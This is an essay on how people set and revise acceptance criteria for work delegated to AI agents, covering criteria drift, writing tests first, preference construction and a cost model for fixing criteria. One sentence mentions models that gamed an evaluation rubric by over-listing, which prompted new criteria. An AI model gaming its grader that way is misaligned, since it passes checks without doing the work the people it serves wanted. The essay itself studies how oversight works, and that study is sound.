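Some newer tools ask people to write a specification and leave the tests to AI. GitHub's Spec Kit, for example, organises AI coding around requirements in ordinary language. Lahiri notes that this makes it easier to trace code back to a requirement, but a computer still can't check the code against such a specification.

In TDAD, a system described in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, one agent turns a written specification into tests before the code is written, and another keeps revising the instructions for the code until the tests pass. TDAD also checks the tests by mutation testing, putting deliberate errors into the code to see whether the tests catch them. People write the specification and review how many errors the tests caught. Mutation testing can't show that the tests express what the person meant. For example, if the specification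 doesn't mention capital letters, a thorough set of tests may enforce the wrong treatment of "Late".

Lahiri recommends testing a formal specification on correct results and then on altered ones, to check that it is sound and complete before anyone writes the program. If a specification for the complaint counter requires only that every cause in the list appear in the result, it will accept the correct count of two late deliveries but also an incorrect count of three, so it needs another condition. A principal can find this gap before seeing any of the agent's work.

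### The Australian government's testing standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) tells government agencies how to develop and test AI systems. *Statement 26* requires agencies to mitigate bias in testing. Its listed measures include designing test cases from the requirements before building the system, keeping some independence between testers and developers, and recording decisions about testing. *Statement 27* adds that people must verify the design of the tests.

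The standard is about testing AI systems, so it doesn't directly cover a principal reviewing one report from an agent. It also sets a rule without showing that the rule works, and the experiments on test-first programming did not measure bias in testers. Still, the standard's reason for writing tests first is to protect the tester's judgment, whereas the programming studies examine whether that order improves the code.

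Statement 26 also suggests two ways to test systems whose output varies or has no single correct answer. One is to run a test repeatedly, with a required pass rate set in advance. The other is metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the input changes. In the complaints example, the principal could shuffle the 400 complaints and run the agent again. The counts for each cause should stay about the same, and the principal can set the allowed difference beforehand without knowing the correct counts.

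### The CURRANTE study

*Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues, January 2026) is a Registered Report that describes a planned study of how people revise tests an AI has drafted. The team does not appear to have published results yet.

Participants will use CURRANTE, an add-on for a popular code editor. They start from a written specification, which a model turns into tests. They can ask for an explanation of a test, delete it or have the model rewrite it. When they are satisfied, the model writes the program and runs the tests. Each participant will solve one problem of medium difficulty. All of them will use the same procedure, so the study can't compare writing tests first with writing them last.

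The study could still reveal something about goal shifting. When a program fails, participants may ask for a new one or change the tests, and CURRANTE records each action with the time. The records should show how often people respond to a failure by changing the tests, but they won't alone show whether a change was an excuse to accept bad code or a correction to a test that had been wrong from the start.

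## When looking at the output teaches people what they want

People who change a test after a program fails it may have learned from the output what the program should do. If this is common, it undermines the argument's third premise, that principals know enough beforehand to write useful criteria. Someone who finds out what they want only by reading outputs can write little more than guesses in advance, and sticking to those guesses could mean rejecting good work.

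### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

The best-known evidence comes from the study in which Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift. They asked nine people who build products on language models to write automatic checks for GPT-3.5's output on a simple task. The model had to list up to three well-known entities (people, companies or other things) from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, mark outputs as good or bad, and see how well the checks agreed with their marks.

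Five of the nine participants both wanted new criteria and reinterpreted old ones. They wanted new criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. The reinterpretations are more troubling. Two participants had a criterion that every entity be a proper noun, and at first they rejected any output that broke it. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

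The ban on hashtags was ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted Nike left out, while another wanted it listed without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the # character. The participant who wanted Nike left out realized this only after grading several outputs. Another participant, who was unsure about the same point, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

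Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine the criteria before judging the outputs. They doubt that more time would have let participants finalize their criteria, because participants were adapting them to the behaviour of one particular model. A new model or a reworded prompt could start the process again. The researchers compare this to the law, where new cases keep testing a standard that never becomes final.

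That conclusion goes further than nine sessions on one task can support. The study shows that people changed their criteria, but it did not measure whether the later criteria were better. It also lacked a true baseline, because participants started by glancing over the table of 100 outputs, and all nine then trimmed and added to criteria suggested by a language model. Some of the drift may therefore be people correcting the model's suggestions rather than revising a standard they had thought through.

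Not every mark reflected what the participant thought of the output. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. A principal who sticks to a criterion just to be consistent can make the same mistake.

### What experts can write before they look

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), did separate the two stages. Its participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used similar services. For each of three requests for advice or tutoring, they spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI-written answers and spent about 15 minutes revising or adding to their criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

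The experts contributed much of their specialist knowledge before seeing any answers. One dietitian required recommended cereals to have less than 20 per cent of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10 per cent for fibre and for protein. Teachers named the solution methods that a good hint should suggest. After the experts had read the answers, their attention shifted, as some of the dietitians' averages show:

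| Subject of the criteria | Written before seeing answers | Added or revised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Follow-up questions for the user | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Whether the answer is easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |

Before reading the answers, no dietitian had written a criterion about whether they were easy to understand. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote as many criteria about this as about dietary information. Reading the answers also prompted more specialist criteria. When one answer recommended potentially harmful diets, a dietitian added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. She might have covered both in advance with a broader rule against restrictive diets, but reading the answer showed her which ones to name.

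After reading the answers, all three groups also started writing criteria that described features the answers already had. One answer began by telling the user that a cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then wrote that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They worry most about the language models, whose later criteria described what was in the answers and did not address what was missing or wrong. A principal who shows a model the agent's report and asks it for criteria may get little more than a description of the report.

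Convergence doesn't prove overfitting, because people who notice the same real strength, such as stating the conclusion first, will also write similar criteria. The study did not test whether the later criteria led to more reliable scores. The instructions also invited participants to refine or add criteria, and no group got the extra 15 minutes without answers to read, so some of the new criteria may have come from the added time and encouragement.

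Teachers face the same choice when they mark essays. Shankar and colleagues cite research on instructors who update their rubrics as common errors emerge, while Szymanski and colleagues cite advice to write the rubric before reading any student's work. Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any output, then bringing them back, if there is enough money, to look for omissions and errors.

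Criteria can also stay fairly stable. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a project in which experts helped set the criteria for a chatbot and then used it. Using it led to no major structural changes to the criteria. But setting the criteria had already involved sample outputs, so the experts may have done most of their learning by then.

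### Building criteria from examples

If people discover their criteria by looking at outputs, they can start there. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a tool that takes this approach with collections of texts such as student essays or patient records. A language model compares pairs of texts and gives reasons for preferring one. Attune merges the reasons into a list of criteria, which the user can edit.

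Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried the tool. Five added criteria and five deleted some. An emergency surgeon added the patient's age to a set of triage criteria after noticing that blood loss is more serious for children. A participant scoring leases deleted a criterion about indemnity clauses because it applied to only one lease. Another participant, who scored essays, liked having criteria drawn from the essays because a rubric written upfront makes it easy to be harsh on the first few.

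Participants rarely returned to the criteria after this first check and spent most of their remaining time adjusting the scores. This is weak evidence against the idea that people never stop revising their criteria, though participants had only 35 to 40 minutes for the scoring task.

People who start from examples can miss qualities that none of the examples have. Attune can find only qualities that appear in the texts, so if no essay cites evidence, none of its comparisons will be about evidence. When participants added their own criteria and found that none of the texts met them, they felt reassured that Attune's list was complete. They could instead have concluded that every text lacked something they wanted.

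Written guidance also added a lot to what Attune found by itself. Chopra and colleagues found that, without feedback, its scores exactly matched expert labels for 60 per cent of patient records, 18 per cent of essays and 56 per cent of product search results. When they added rules based on each dataset's own scoring guidelines, the figures rose to 86, 58 and 62 per cent. The test probably overstates the benefit of the guidelines, since the experts who labelled the data may well have followed them.

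There is some measured evidence that looking at cases helps people express what they want. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 sessions in which people defined a subjective category of image, such as "healthy food", and then labelled borderline images. Someone might see a salad covered in creamy dressing and decide that only a light drizzle counts as healthy. A model then used the written definition to sort images. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, was 7.5 per cent higher than with definitions that a model had expanded automatically, and more than 3 per cent higher than with definitions that people had refined without the system's help.

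The team scored the model against the users' own labels, so the result shows that the definitions captured people's judgments better, not that the judgments improved. Such definitions are still useful to a principal who can recognize good work but can't describe it.

Two studies compared machine-written criteria with a more independent standard. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), software refined its criteria using experts' comments, and the revised criteria covered more of a reference list. In some subjects the software also added more criteria that did not belong, but overall agreement with the list improved in four of the six subjects. *SkillCoach* (2026) reports that repeated revision raised coverage of the points in a human reference from about 72 to 84 per cent. These results show that later criteria can be better, but software made the revisions, and a person doing the same might be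 influenced by a deadline or a preference for one of the outputs.

### When judgments move without a new reason

People sometimes change their judgment without learning anything about their aims. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one control, an idea from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The control was the same in both rounds, but the researchers didn't know that an idea would be repeated.

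The control's average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01, so the researchers may not have become more lenient, despite the paper's title. The evidence is clearer that individuals rated inconsistently. The agreement between their two ratings of the control was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed.

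Between the rounds, the team had tuned its AI system to the first set of ratings. The AI ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher, but after the team subtracted the change in each person's rating of the control idea, they scored 0.16 points lower, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The higher scores were therefore weak evidence of better ideas, though the correction relies on a single control idea per person, so it doesn't prove that the tuning failed. A principal who suspects that their own standard has changed could likewise hide an old report among the new ones and grade it again.

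The researchers' priorities seemed steadier than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities. Together with the dietitians' early criteria, this suggests that people may know which qualities matter before they can say how much of each is enough.

A criterion's meaning can change even when its name stays the same. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. They merged separate criteria into a few general impressions, and some took "usefulness" to mean staying on topic or general credibility. They also relied on superficial signs of quality, such as length and the number of references. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar problem among people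 who label data. Their idea of a category such as spam can change while they work, so that early and late labels no longer agree.

A reviewer's standard can also shift with the mix of cases they see. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports an experiment in which participants began to count milder symptoms as mental illness as clear ones became rarer, though the effect was small. But according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people searching for something rare usually become more reluctant to say they have found it, and feedback on their answers can affect which way they shift. A principal who has read many good reports might therefore start to treat trivial slips as errors or stop noticing real ones.

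### Four kinds of change

Criteria drift, then, covers changes that deserve different treatment. After reading the complaints report, with its 33 matches, four pages and unexpected finding about the software update, the principal might change the criteria in any of these ways:

| Kind of change | Example | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering an unforeseen need | The report must say whether complaints followed a particular event | The company may be able to reverse the event |
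| Clarifying a vague term | "Cause" means what went wrong, not which department was responsible | The reader needs to know what to fix |
| Correcting a mistaken threshold | 34 matches are enough, not 36 | Two careful people agree on only 34 of the 40 |
| Lowering the bar to fit | 33 matches are enough, not 36 | This report found something interesting |

An agent's behaviour can create the need for a criterion that nobody foresaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes AI training in which software compared outputs and added criteria as new errors appeared. Some of the new criteria penalized answers that gamed the original rubric by listing or specifying too much. It is hard to write such a criterion before seeing how a model games the existing ones.

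Lowering the bar is often goal shifting, but it can also happen when a principal doesn't want a particular verdict. For example, a principal who reads ten weak reports may start to think of 33 matches as normal.

### Would the reason have been convincing beforehand?

To tell learning from lowering their standards, the principal can ask whether they would have endorsed the change if someone had given them the reason before they saw this output. Suppose a colleague had said that many complaints might follow a single event, and asked whether the report should check for one. The principal would probably have said yes, so the new criterion is reasonable. But it doesn't excuse the 33 matches. If the agent used the same labels to count the 120 complaints that followed the update, the accuracy of those labels matters even more now.

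The interesting discovery is no reason to accept fewer matching labels, because it doesn't affect how accurate the labels need to be. Evidence that careful people agree on only 34 labels would be a good reason, and a colleague could have supplied it before the agent started. But it would lower the threshold only to 34, and the report would still be one label short.

The hashtag criterion passes easily. Anyone could have asked the participants beforehand whether "#Nike" in a tweet should put Nike on the list, and they could have answered from what they needed the list for. Seeing the outputs prompted the question, but the participants didn't need the outputs to answer it. Much criteria drift may be like this. Such drift threatens the third premise less, because the principal can settle the question before looking at the output if someone thinks of it early or a tool like TiCoder generates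 it.

For the proper-noun criterion, the answer depends on the reason. "The model often lists common nouns" describes the model's behaviour rather than the user's needs, so it would hardly have convinced anyone before they saw the output. A better reason would be that some useful entries, such as "inflation", are not proper nouns. The prompt asked for entities found in a source like Wikipedia, which has an article on inflation. But that reason supports a different criterion, that every entry should have an encyclopedia article. A list containing only "inflation" would meet this criterion but fail "most entities are proper nouns". Shankar and colleagues describe participants as fitting their criteria to the model's behaviour, which suggests that these two lowered the bar, but they don't report the two participants' reasons.

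This test works poorly for qualities people have to experience. A principal might ask for a calm tone, then find that the calm report sounds indifferent to angry customers. They might not have believed this if someone had told them, yet the change could be a real improvement. Hindsight bias is another problem. Once principals have read about the software update, they may feel sure they would always have wanted to know about it. A colleague who hasn't seen the report can give a more trustworthy answer.

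### Does the change treat rival outputs alike?

Suppose a second agent's report matches 37 labels and fits on two pages, but misses the software update. It passes under the original criteria, and the first report fails. If the principal now says that 33 matches are enough, they should also accept a dull report with 33 matches. If they wouldn't, they are making an exception for a report they like rather than deciding that 33 is accurate enough.

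A change can be unfair even if it applies to everyone. If the principal now allows four pages, both reports meet the new limit, but the agents worked under different rules, and the second may have left out useful detail to stay within the old limit.

The test does not help in the proper-noun case. Each list has at most three entities, so requiring "most" to be proper nouns allows one common noun in a list of three and none in a shorter list. The participants could apply this rule equally to any model. A rival that listed only proper nouns would then lose its advantage, which is fair only if common nouns are harmless, and applying the rule evenly cannot show whether they are.

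### Do the changes always favour the output in hand?

A single change to the criteria that favours the output proves little, because correcting a threshold that was too strict would also favour it. Several such changes in a row are more suspicious. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt the output, five in a row would all help it only about 3 per cent of the time.

But the odds are not even if the principal reconsiders the criteria only when a report fails. Any change that alters the verdict then turns a rejection into an acceptance, even if the reason for the change is sound. A run of favourable changes may therefore just mean that the principal looks for mistakes in the criteria only after a failure. If the principal wants to reject the work, the warning sign is a run of changes that make the criteria stricter.

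By this test, the drift that Shankar and colleagues observed was only partly a lowering of standards. Participants relaxed the proper-noun criterion, but they also wanted new criteria for the bad outputs they discovered, which made the overall standard stricter. Similarly, the dietitian who ruled out the paleo diet added a criterion that the answer in front of her failed. In the complaints example, a requirement to report any triggering event favours the report in hand, while a stricter definition of "cause" could reduce its 33 matches. If the principal adopts only the requirement, that is a reason to reconsider the definition, but it doesn't show that the requirement was wrong.

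## The cost of fixing criteria while intentions are still forming

Asking whether a reason would have convinced the principal beforehand assumes that the principal already had an aim. Decades of research on choice suggest that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one. If so, criteria written early may record a guess that the principal later has no reason to follow.

### Preferences constructed in the asking

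In his 1995 review article *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct preferences while answering a question instead of reporting ones they already had. In one study he describes, people at a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The riskier one gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. About half the people chose the safer bet, but 87 per cent of them then put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the odds when choosing and on the size of the prize when pricing.

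Another of Slovic's examples is closer to writing acceptance criteria. Researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. The programme that saved more lives was chosen by 67 per cent. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People gave the most important quality, lives saved, more weight when choosing than when setting a trade-off.

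Writing "at least 36 matches and at most two pages" is like setting a trade-off, while judging a finished report is more like choosing. So a principal may disagree with their own criteria when they see the report, even if they have learned nothing new and no irrelevant feature has influenced them.

The theory has limits. Slovic applies it to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and in a later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic ask whether we must "sometimes" construct our preferences on the spot. Some economists could not eliminate preference reversals by raising the stakes, but others did so in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A principal who has ordered the same monthly report for a year is more like the traders in those markets than a principal ordering it for the first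 time is.

### What "the principal's intention" refers to

The principal's intention may be a complete standard that they have not written down, like the z in the formula for judging. Writing criteria then means copying that standard accurately. But if people construct their preferences, z may have gaps that careful copying would not fill.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models such gaps with two sets. The first contains the requirements a user can already express at a given turn of a conversation. The second contains refinements of those requirements that the user has not formed but would adopt if a question or a draft brought them up. Each turn can move refinements from the second set to the first. Someone who wants a poem about a pet, for example, may adopt "cat" after reading a draft about one, but can't answer "What type of pet?" beforehand. On this account, before any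 output exists, a user has a few requirements and is ready to adopt others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some users may lack even an initial direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they come to want.

Delegated work usually has a purpose that gives the principal a firm starting point. In the complaints example, the principal may have no view on how to group the causes but does want fewer complaints. A criterion misstates the intention if the principal would drop it after judging several different outputs against that purpose. One output is not enough, because a preference formed from a single report may reflect only that report.

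The theory also offers some support for writing criteria early. Slovic quotes the advice that people who elicit values should work as architects building a defensible expression of value, not as archaeologists digging for one. If the principal has to construct a standard anyway, it may be better to do so deliberately than while reading a fluent report, although doing it early risks building the standard with too little information.

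### "I'll know it when I see it"

Software developers met this problem long before language models. In *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (1988), Boehm describes users who cannot say what they want but promise, "I'll know it when I see it." The phrase became common enough to be shortened to IKIWISI, and in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (2000), Boehm lists it among the developments that complicated the older practice of settling requirements first.

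In the 1988 article, Boehm says complete specifications are the most effective way to start on compilers and secure operating systems, but that for interactive applications they led many projects to write elaborate descriptions of poorly understood user interfaces and then large amounts of unusable code. The difference makes sense because the definition of a programming language settles most of what a compiler must do, while people have to use a screen to find out whether it is convenient.

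Boehm also criticizes building first and planning later, because temporary workarounds can become permanent. In his example, developers improve confusing equipment codes, then learn that a committee has just made the old codes the company standard.

Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, compared the two approaches in an experiment. Seven student teams at UCLA had ten weeks to build the same program, an interactive tool for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams wrote specifications of the requirements and design before the code, while three had to build and try out a prototype by the halfway point. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages, along with those from a 1990 follow-up at Aalborg University in which two teams mixed the approaches:

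| Average per team | Specified first (4 teams) | Prototyped first (3 teams) | Mixed, 1990 (2 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Functionality (0–10) | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness (0–10) | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use (0–10) | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning (0–10) | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

The four scores add up to about 18 for each of the original groups, but the prototyping teams wrote about 40 per cent less code and worked about 45 per cent fewer hours. Both groups produced roughly six lines of code an hour, so the prototyping teams saved time by building smaller programs, not by working faster.

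This evidence is weak. The prototyping teams had more programming experience (53 months on average against 36), which may explain some of their advantage. The researchers also scored the programs themselves. The mixed teams scored highest, but they had better tools and fewer competing courses, and their supervisors were among the judges. Mathiassen and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute scores of the two experiments.

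The students also wrote their own specifications, and no client had to accept or reject the result, so the experiment provides little evidence about verdicts. It does suggest that specifications tend to miss how a program feels to use. The teams that specified first did worse on this, though they did better on functions and robustness. The dietitians' early criteria for AI answers had a similar gap.

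### Stating a wish to a language model

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) divides the difficulty of instructing a language model into three gaps. People may not know what the model can do, how to tell it what they need, or what to expect from the output and how to evaluate it. The third gap is the most relevant to acceptance criteria. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes overcoming this gulf as a core challenge. Many tools do not address it because their designers assume users already know the outcome they want. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) found that the most common pattern was to translate a stated outcome into a detailed specification without checking whether the user had settled on that outcome.

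Mathematicians have the same difficulty, even with precise problems. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 of them as they used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for improving programs by trial and selection. Before each search, the user has to supply an evaluation function that scores every candidate, and the agent cannot modify it. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months, usually more than one per problem. One of them "deliberately didn't spend too long" thinking about what to ask for, because it seemed easier to correct the system's guess.

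The evaluation function sometimes changed while the goal stayed the same. One participant wanted a construction that used fewer hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions), but the agent couldn't tell from the score whether it was getting closer. The participant and the developers discussed giving credit for near misses. The participant warned that a 99 per cent solution could be very different from a complete one, so a developer suggested a heavy penalty for whatever a construction missed.

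Kim and colleagues had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. They trained one assistant to offer options when a user's wishes were vague, and 84 per cent of its users rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the ordinary model. With about 25 people per group, that difference is about one person. A more useful finding is that only 4 of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference. People mostly added to their wishes or made them more specific, which suggests early criteria are more likely to be incomplete than wrong. But these were short writing tasks, and nobody had to commit to criteria before starting.

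### The time spent writing

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners who write specifications for coding agents, as well as on online discussions and software projects. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably with specifications, but that planning and review took more effort. Many used specifications selectively, mainly for new features. Wang and colleagues similarly object to using tests as the default check on everything an agent produces, because many interactions do not justify the work.

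An agent can now draft a specification in minutes, which saves the principal much of the writing, but the principal must still read and correct the draft. Not all of that time is wasted. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that individuals may benefit mainly from clarifying what they want before they delegate.

Skipping this step can also waste time later. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral", in which the agent guesses at unstated constraints, the user rejects the result, and each new request produces another misunderstanding. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned fully specified tasks into conversations in which the user revealed, revised or redirected the request. Performance dropped substantially across model families. A principal who works out what they want by talking to an agent may therefore get better results by writing it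 all down afterwards and starting a new session.

### Fixation on an early idea

If the criteria ask for the five most common causes, an agent that reads them will list five causes, even if a timeline of the complaints would have been more useful. The first idea is rarely the only one worth considering. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people facing important personal decisions identified fewer than half of their alternatives when the full set was not obvious.

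Their title also suggests a remedy, which is to think about objectives to find more alternatives. A principal can do this by writing criteria that state what the work is for and leave its form open. For example, "shows a manager which problem to fix first" allows for a timeline, which "lists five causes" would rule out.

Looking at the output first can also cause fixation. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to move away from complete, polished AI outputs. In *Intention Is All You Need*, Sarkar (2024) draws on several studies to argue that generative AI makes people's intentions more alike. A principal who wants to explore should therefore ask for several different rough drafts rather than one finished report.

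### Rejecting work better than imagined

Suppose the agent groups the complaints by the step at which each order went wrong, and shows that one confusing form leads to three of the most common causes. This might be the most useful report the principal could get, but it fails the criterion that the report list five causes with counts. No published study appears to have measured how often fixed criteria exclude such work.

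The loss is small if the agent can produce another version in minutes, since the principal can keep the rejected report and ask for its best idea in the next one. It is larger if the work took days or if the principal throws the report away. Reversals were rare in the writing study, which is somewhat reassuring, but a requirement about form can exclude good work even when the principal's preferences never reverse. Amending the criteria and recording the changes can reduce the loss further.

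### False confidence in a list

A written list can look complete when it is not. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports a study in which business students listed everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. They then read a list of 28 possible objectives and ticked those relevant to them. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked an average of 6.0 objectives they had thought of themselves and 7.6 they had not. Ten per cent had left the objective they ranked first off their own list, and 71 per cent had left off at least one of their top five.

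Students may have ticked some objectives only because something like "availability of electives" sounds relevant once somebody suggests it. That is less likely to explain why they ranked such objectives among their top five. Either way, a principal who writes four criteria from memory should expect to have missed some.

In later experiments, reported in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people listed more objectives, without a loss of quality, when they were given the names of categories or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Giving sample objectives helped less. An AI system could use the same prompts before the principal opens any output, for example by asking for criteria about accuracy, readers, format and later use.

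### Looking first when drafts are cheap

The classic argument for specifying first rested on the assumption that building the wrong thing was expensive. The prototyping teams at UCLA spent 325 hours each, but an agent may produce a rough version of a small program in minutes. This greatly weakens the argument against looking at a draft before writing criteria, at least as far as the effort of producing the draft is concerned. Reading the draft still takes time, and it may still fix the principal's attention on one idea.

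AlphaEvolve's users could run the starting program and its evaluation function in a quick local test before beginning a full search, which could take thousands of calls to language models over several days. Many corrected their instructions at that stage. Similarly, a principal with 400 complaints to analyse can have the agent analyse 20 first, use the result to write the criteria, and settle them before the agent analyses all 400.

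### An illustrative break-even model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these drawbacks compare with the benefits. Out of 100 outputs, 60 are good and 40 are bad. Accepting a bad output loses 3 units, and rejecting a good one loses 1.

- A principal who judges freely after looking wrongly accepts 16 outputs and wrongly rejects 3. The loss is 16 × 3 + 3 = 51.
- A principal with fixed criteria that match the intention wrongly accepts 6 and wrongly rejects 6. The loss is 6 × 3 + 6 = 24, plus 10 for writing the criteria, or 34.
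- If the criteria misstate the intention, the verdicts are no better than a coin toss. The principal wrongly accepts 20 and wrongly rejects 30, for a loss of 90, or 100 with the cost of writing.

If criteria misstate the intention in a share q of tasks, the average loss from fixing them is 34(1 − q) + 100q, or 34 + 66q. This is below 51 only when q is less than 17/66, or about 26 per cent. A principal should therefore fix the criteria if they expect to get them badly wrong in one task out of ten, but not if they expect to do so in one out of three.

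The coin toss is a harsh assumption if early criteria are usually incomplete rather than wrong. An incomplete list lets bad work through but gives no extra reason to reject good work. If the faulty criteria wrongly accept 20 outputs but wrongly reject only 6, the total loss, including writing the criteria, is 76, and the break-even share rises to 40 per cent.

If the principal judges freely with fewer errors than in the model, wrongly accepting only 10 outputs, the loss from judging freely also falls, to 33. Fixing criteria then never gives a lower loss, even if the criteria are always right. The case for early criteria therefore depends on how much seeing the output distorts the principal's verdicts.

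AI drafts can lower the cost of fixing criteria in two ways. If an AI draft of the criteria halves the cost of writing them from 10 to 5, the break-even share rises to 33 per cent. A trial on a small sample may also reduce q, the share of tasks in which the principal would misstate the intention. If q is 30 per cent, fixing criteria costs 53.8 on average, slightly more than judging freely. If a trial adds 5 units but cuts q to 10 per cent, the average falls to 45.6, including the trial.

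### Which tasks favour early criteria

The cost of accepting bad work changes the answer a great deal. If that cost is c and everything else stays the same, the break-even share is (10c − 13)/(14c + 24):

| Cost of a wrong acceptance | Loss when judging freely | Loss with criteria that match the intention | Fixing pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 22 | never |
| 2 | 35 | 28 | 13% |
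| 3 | 51 | 34 | 26% |
| 5 | 83 | 46 | 39% |
| 10 | 163 | 76 | 53% |

When the two kinds of error do equal harm, the 10 units spent on writing criteria outweigh the improvement in the verdicts. This applies to choosing a picture for an internal slide, where a poor choice does little harm and the principal can't easily describe a good one. Early criteria are more worthwhile for tasks such as payroll calculations and Boehm's compilers and secure operating systems, where a wrong acceptance does a lot of harm and the principal knows what a correct result looks like. Repeated tasks also favour early criteria, because the principal can use the same criteria for many outputs and has seen enough earlier ones to be less likely to misstate them.

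The hardest cases are those where errors do serious harm and intentions are still unsettled, such as designing a control panel for medical equipment. The more harm a wrong acceptance does, the higher the break-even share, but q may be high as well. A cheap prototype is most useful in these cases, provided that the principal fixes the criteria before judging the real design.

A principal can estimate q roughly from experience. If they abandoned important criteria for good reasons in 6 of their last 20 similar tasks, the estimate is 30 per cent, just above the break-even point in the original model. The true share may be higher, because this count misses tasks in which nobody noticed that the criteria were wrong.

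In many tasks, the principal can specify some parts but not others. In Boehm's spiral model, developers decide how much to specify in each part by weighing the risk of writing too little against the risk of writing too much. In the complaints example, mislabelled complaints could lead the company to fix the wrong problem, and the principal already knows what a correct label is, so it makes sense to set the requirement of 36 matches in advance. The same goes for verbatim quotations. The principal has less reason to insist on exactly five causes or two pages before seeing how the agent handles a small sample.

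## Work that meets the written criteria and still fails

Even a principal who knows exactly what they want has to turn it into a finite list, which can leave out something important. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do tax work, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly answered that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of her gain. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because the break requires her to have lived in the flat for two of the five years before the sale. The omission could be expensive if the sale fell through and she had to find another buyer.

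The agent's answer meets the criterion "correctly compares the two dates", but that criterion does not capture what Anna wants. Her case contradicts the argument's fourth premise, that written criteria capture what principals want.

### Meeting the words without serving the aim

In the complaints example, the principal requires quotations to be verbatim so that readers can trust the evidence, but a report with no quotations also meets that criterion. Similarly, an agent could name five causes that are too broad for any manager to act on, such as "problems with delivery". This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to exploit the list, because many different reports fit the principal's words and the principal would be happy with only some of them.

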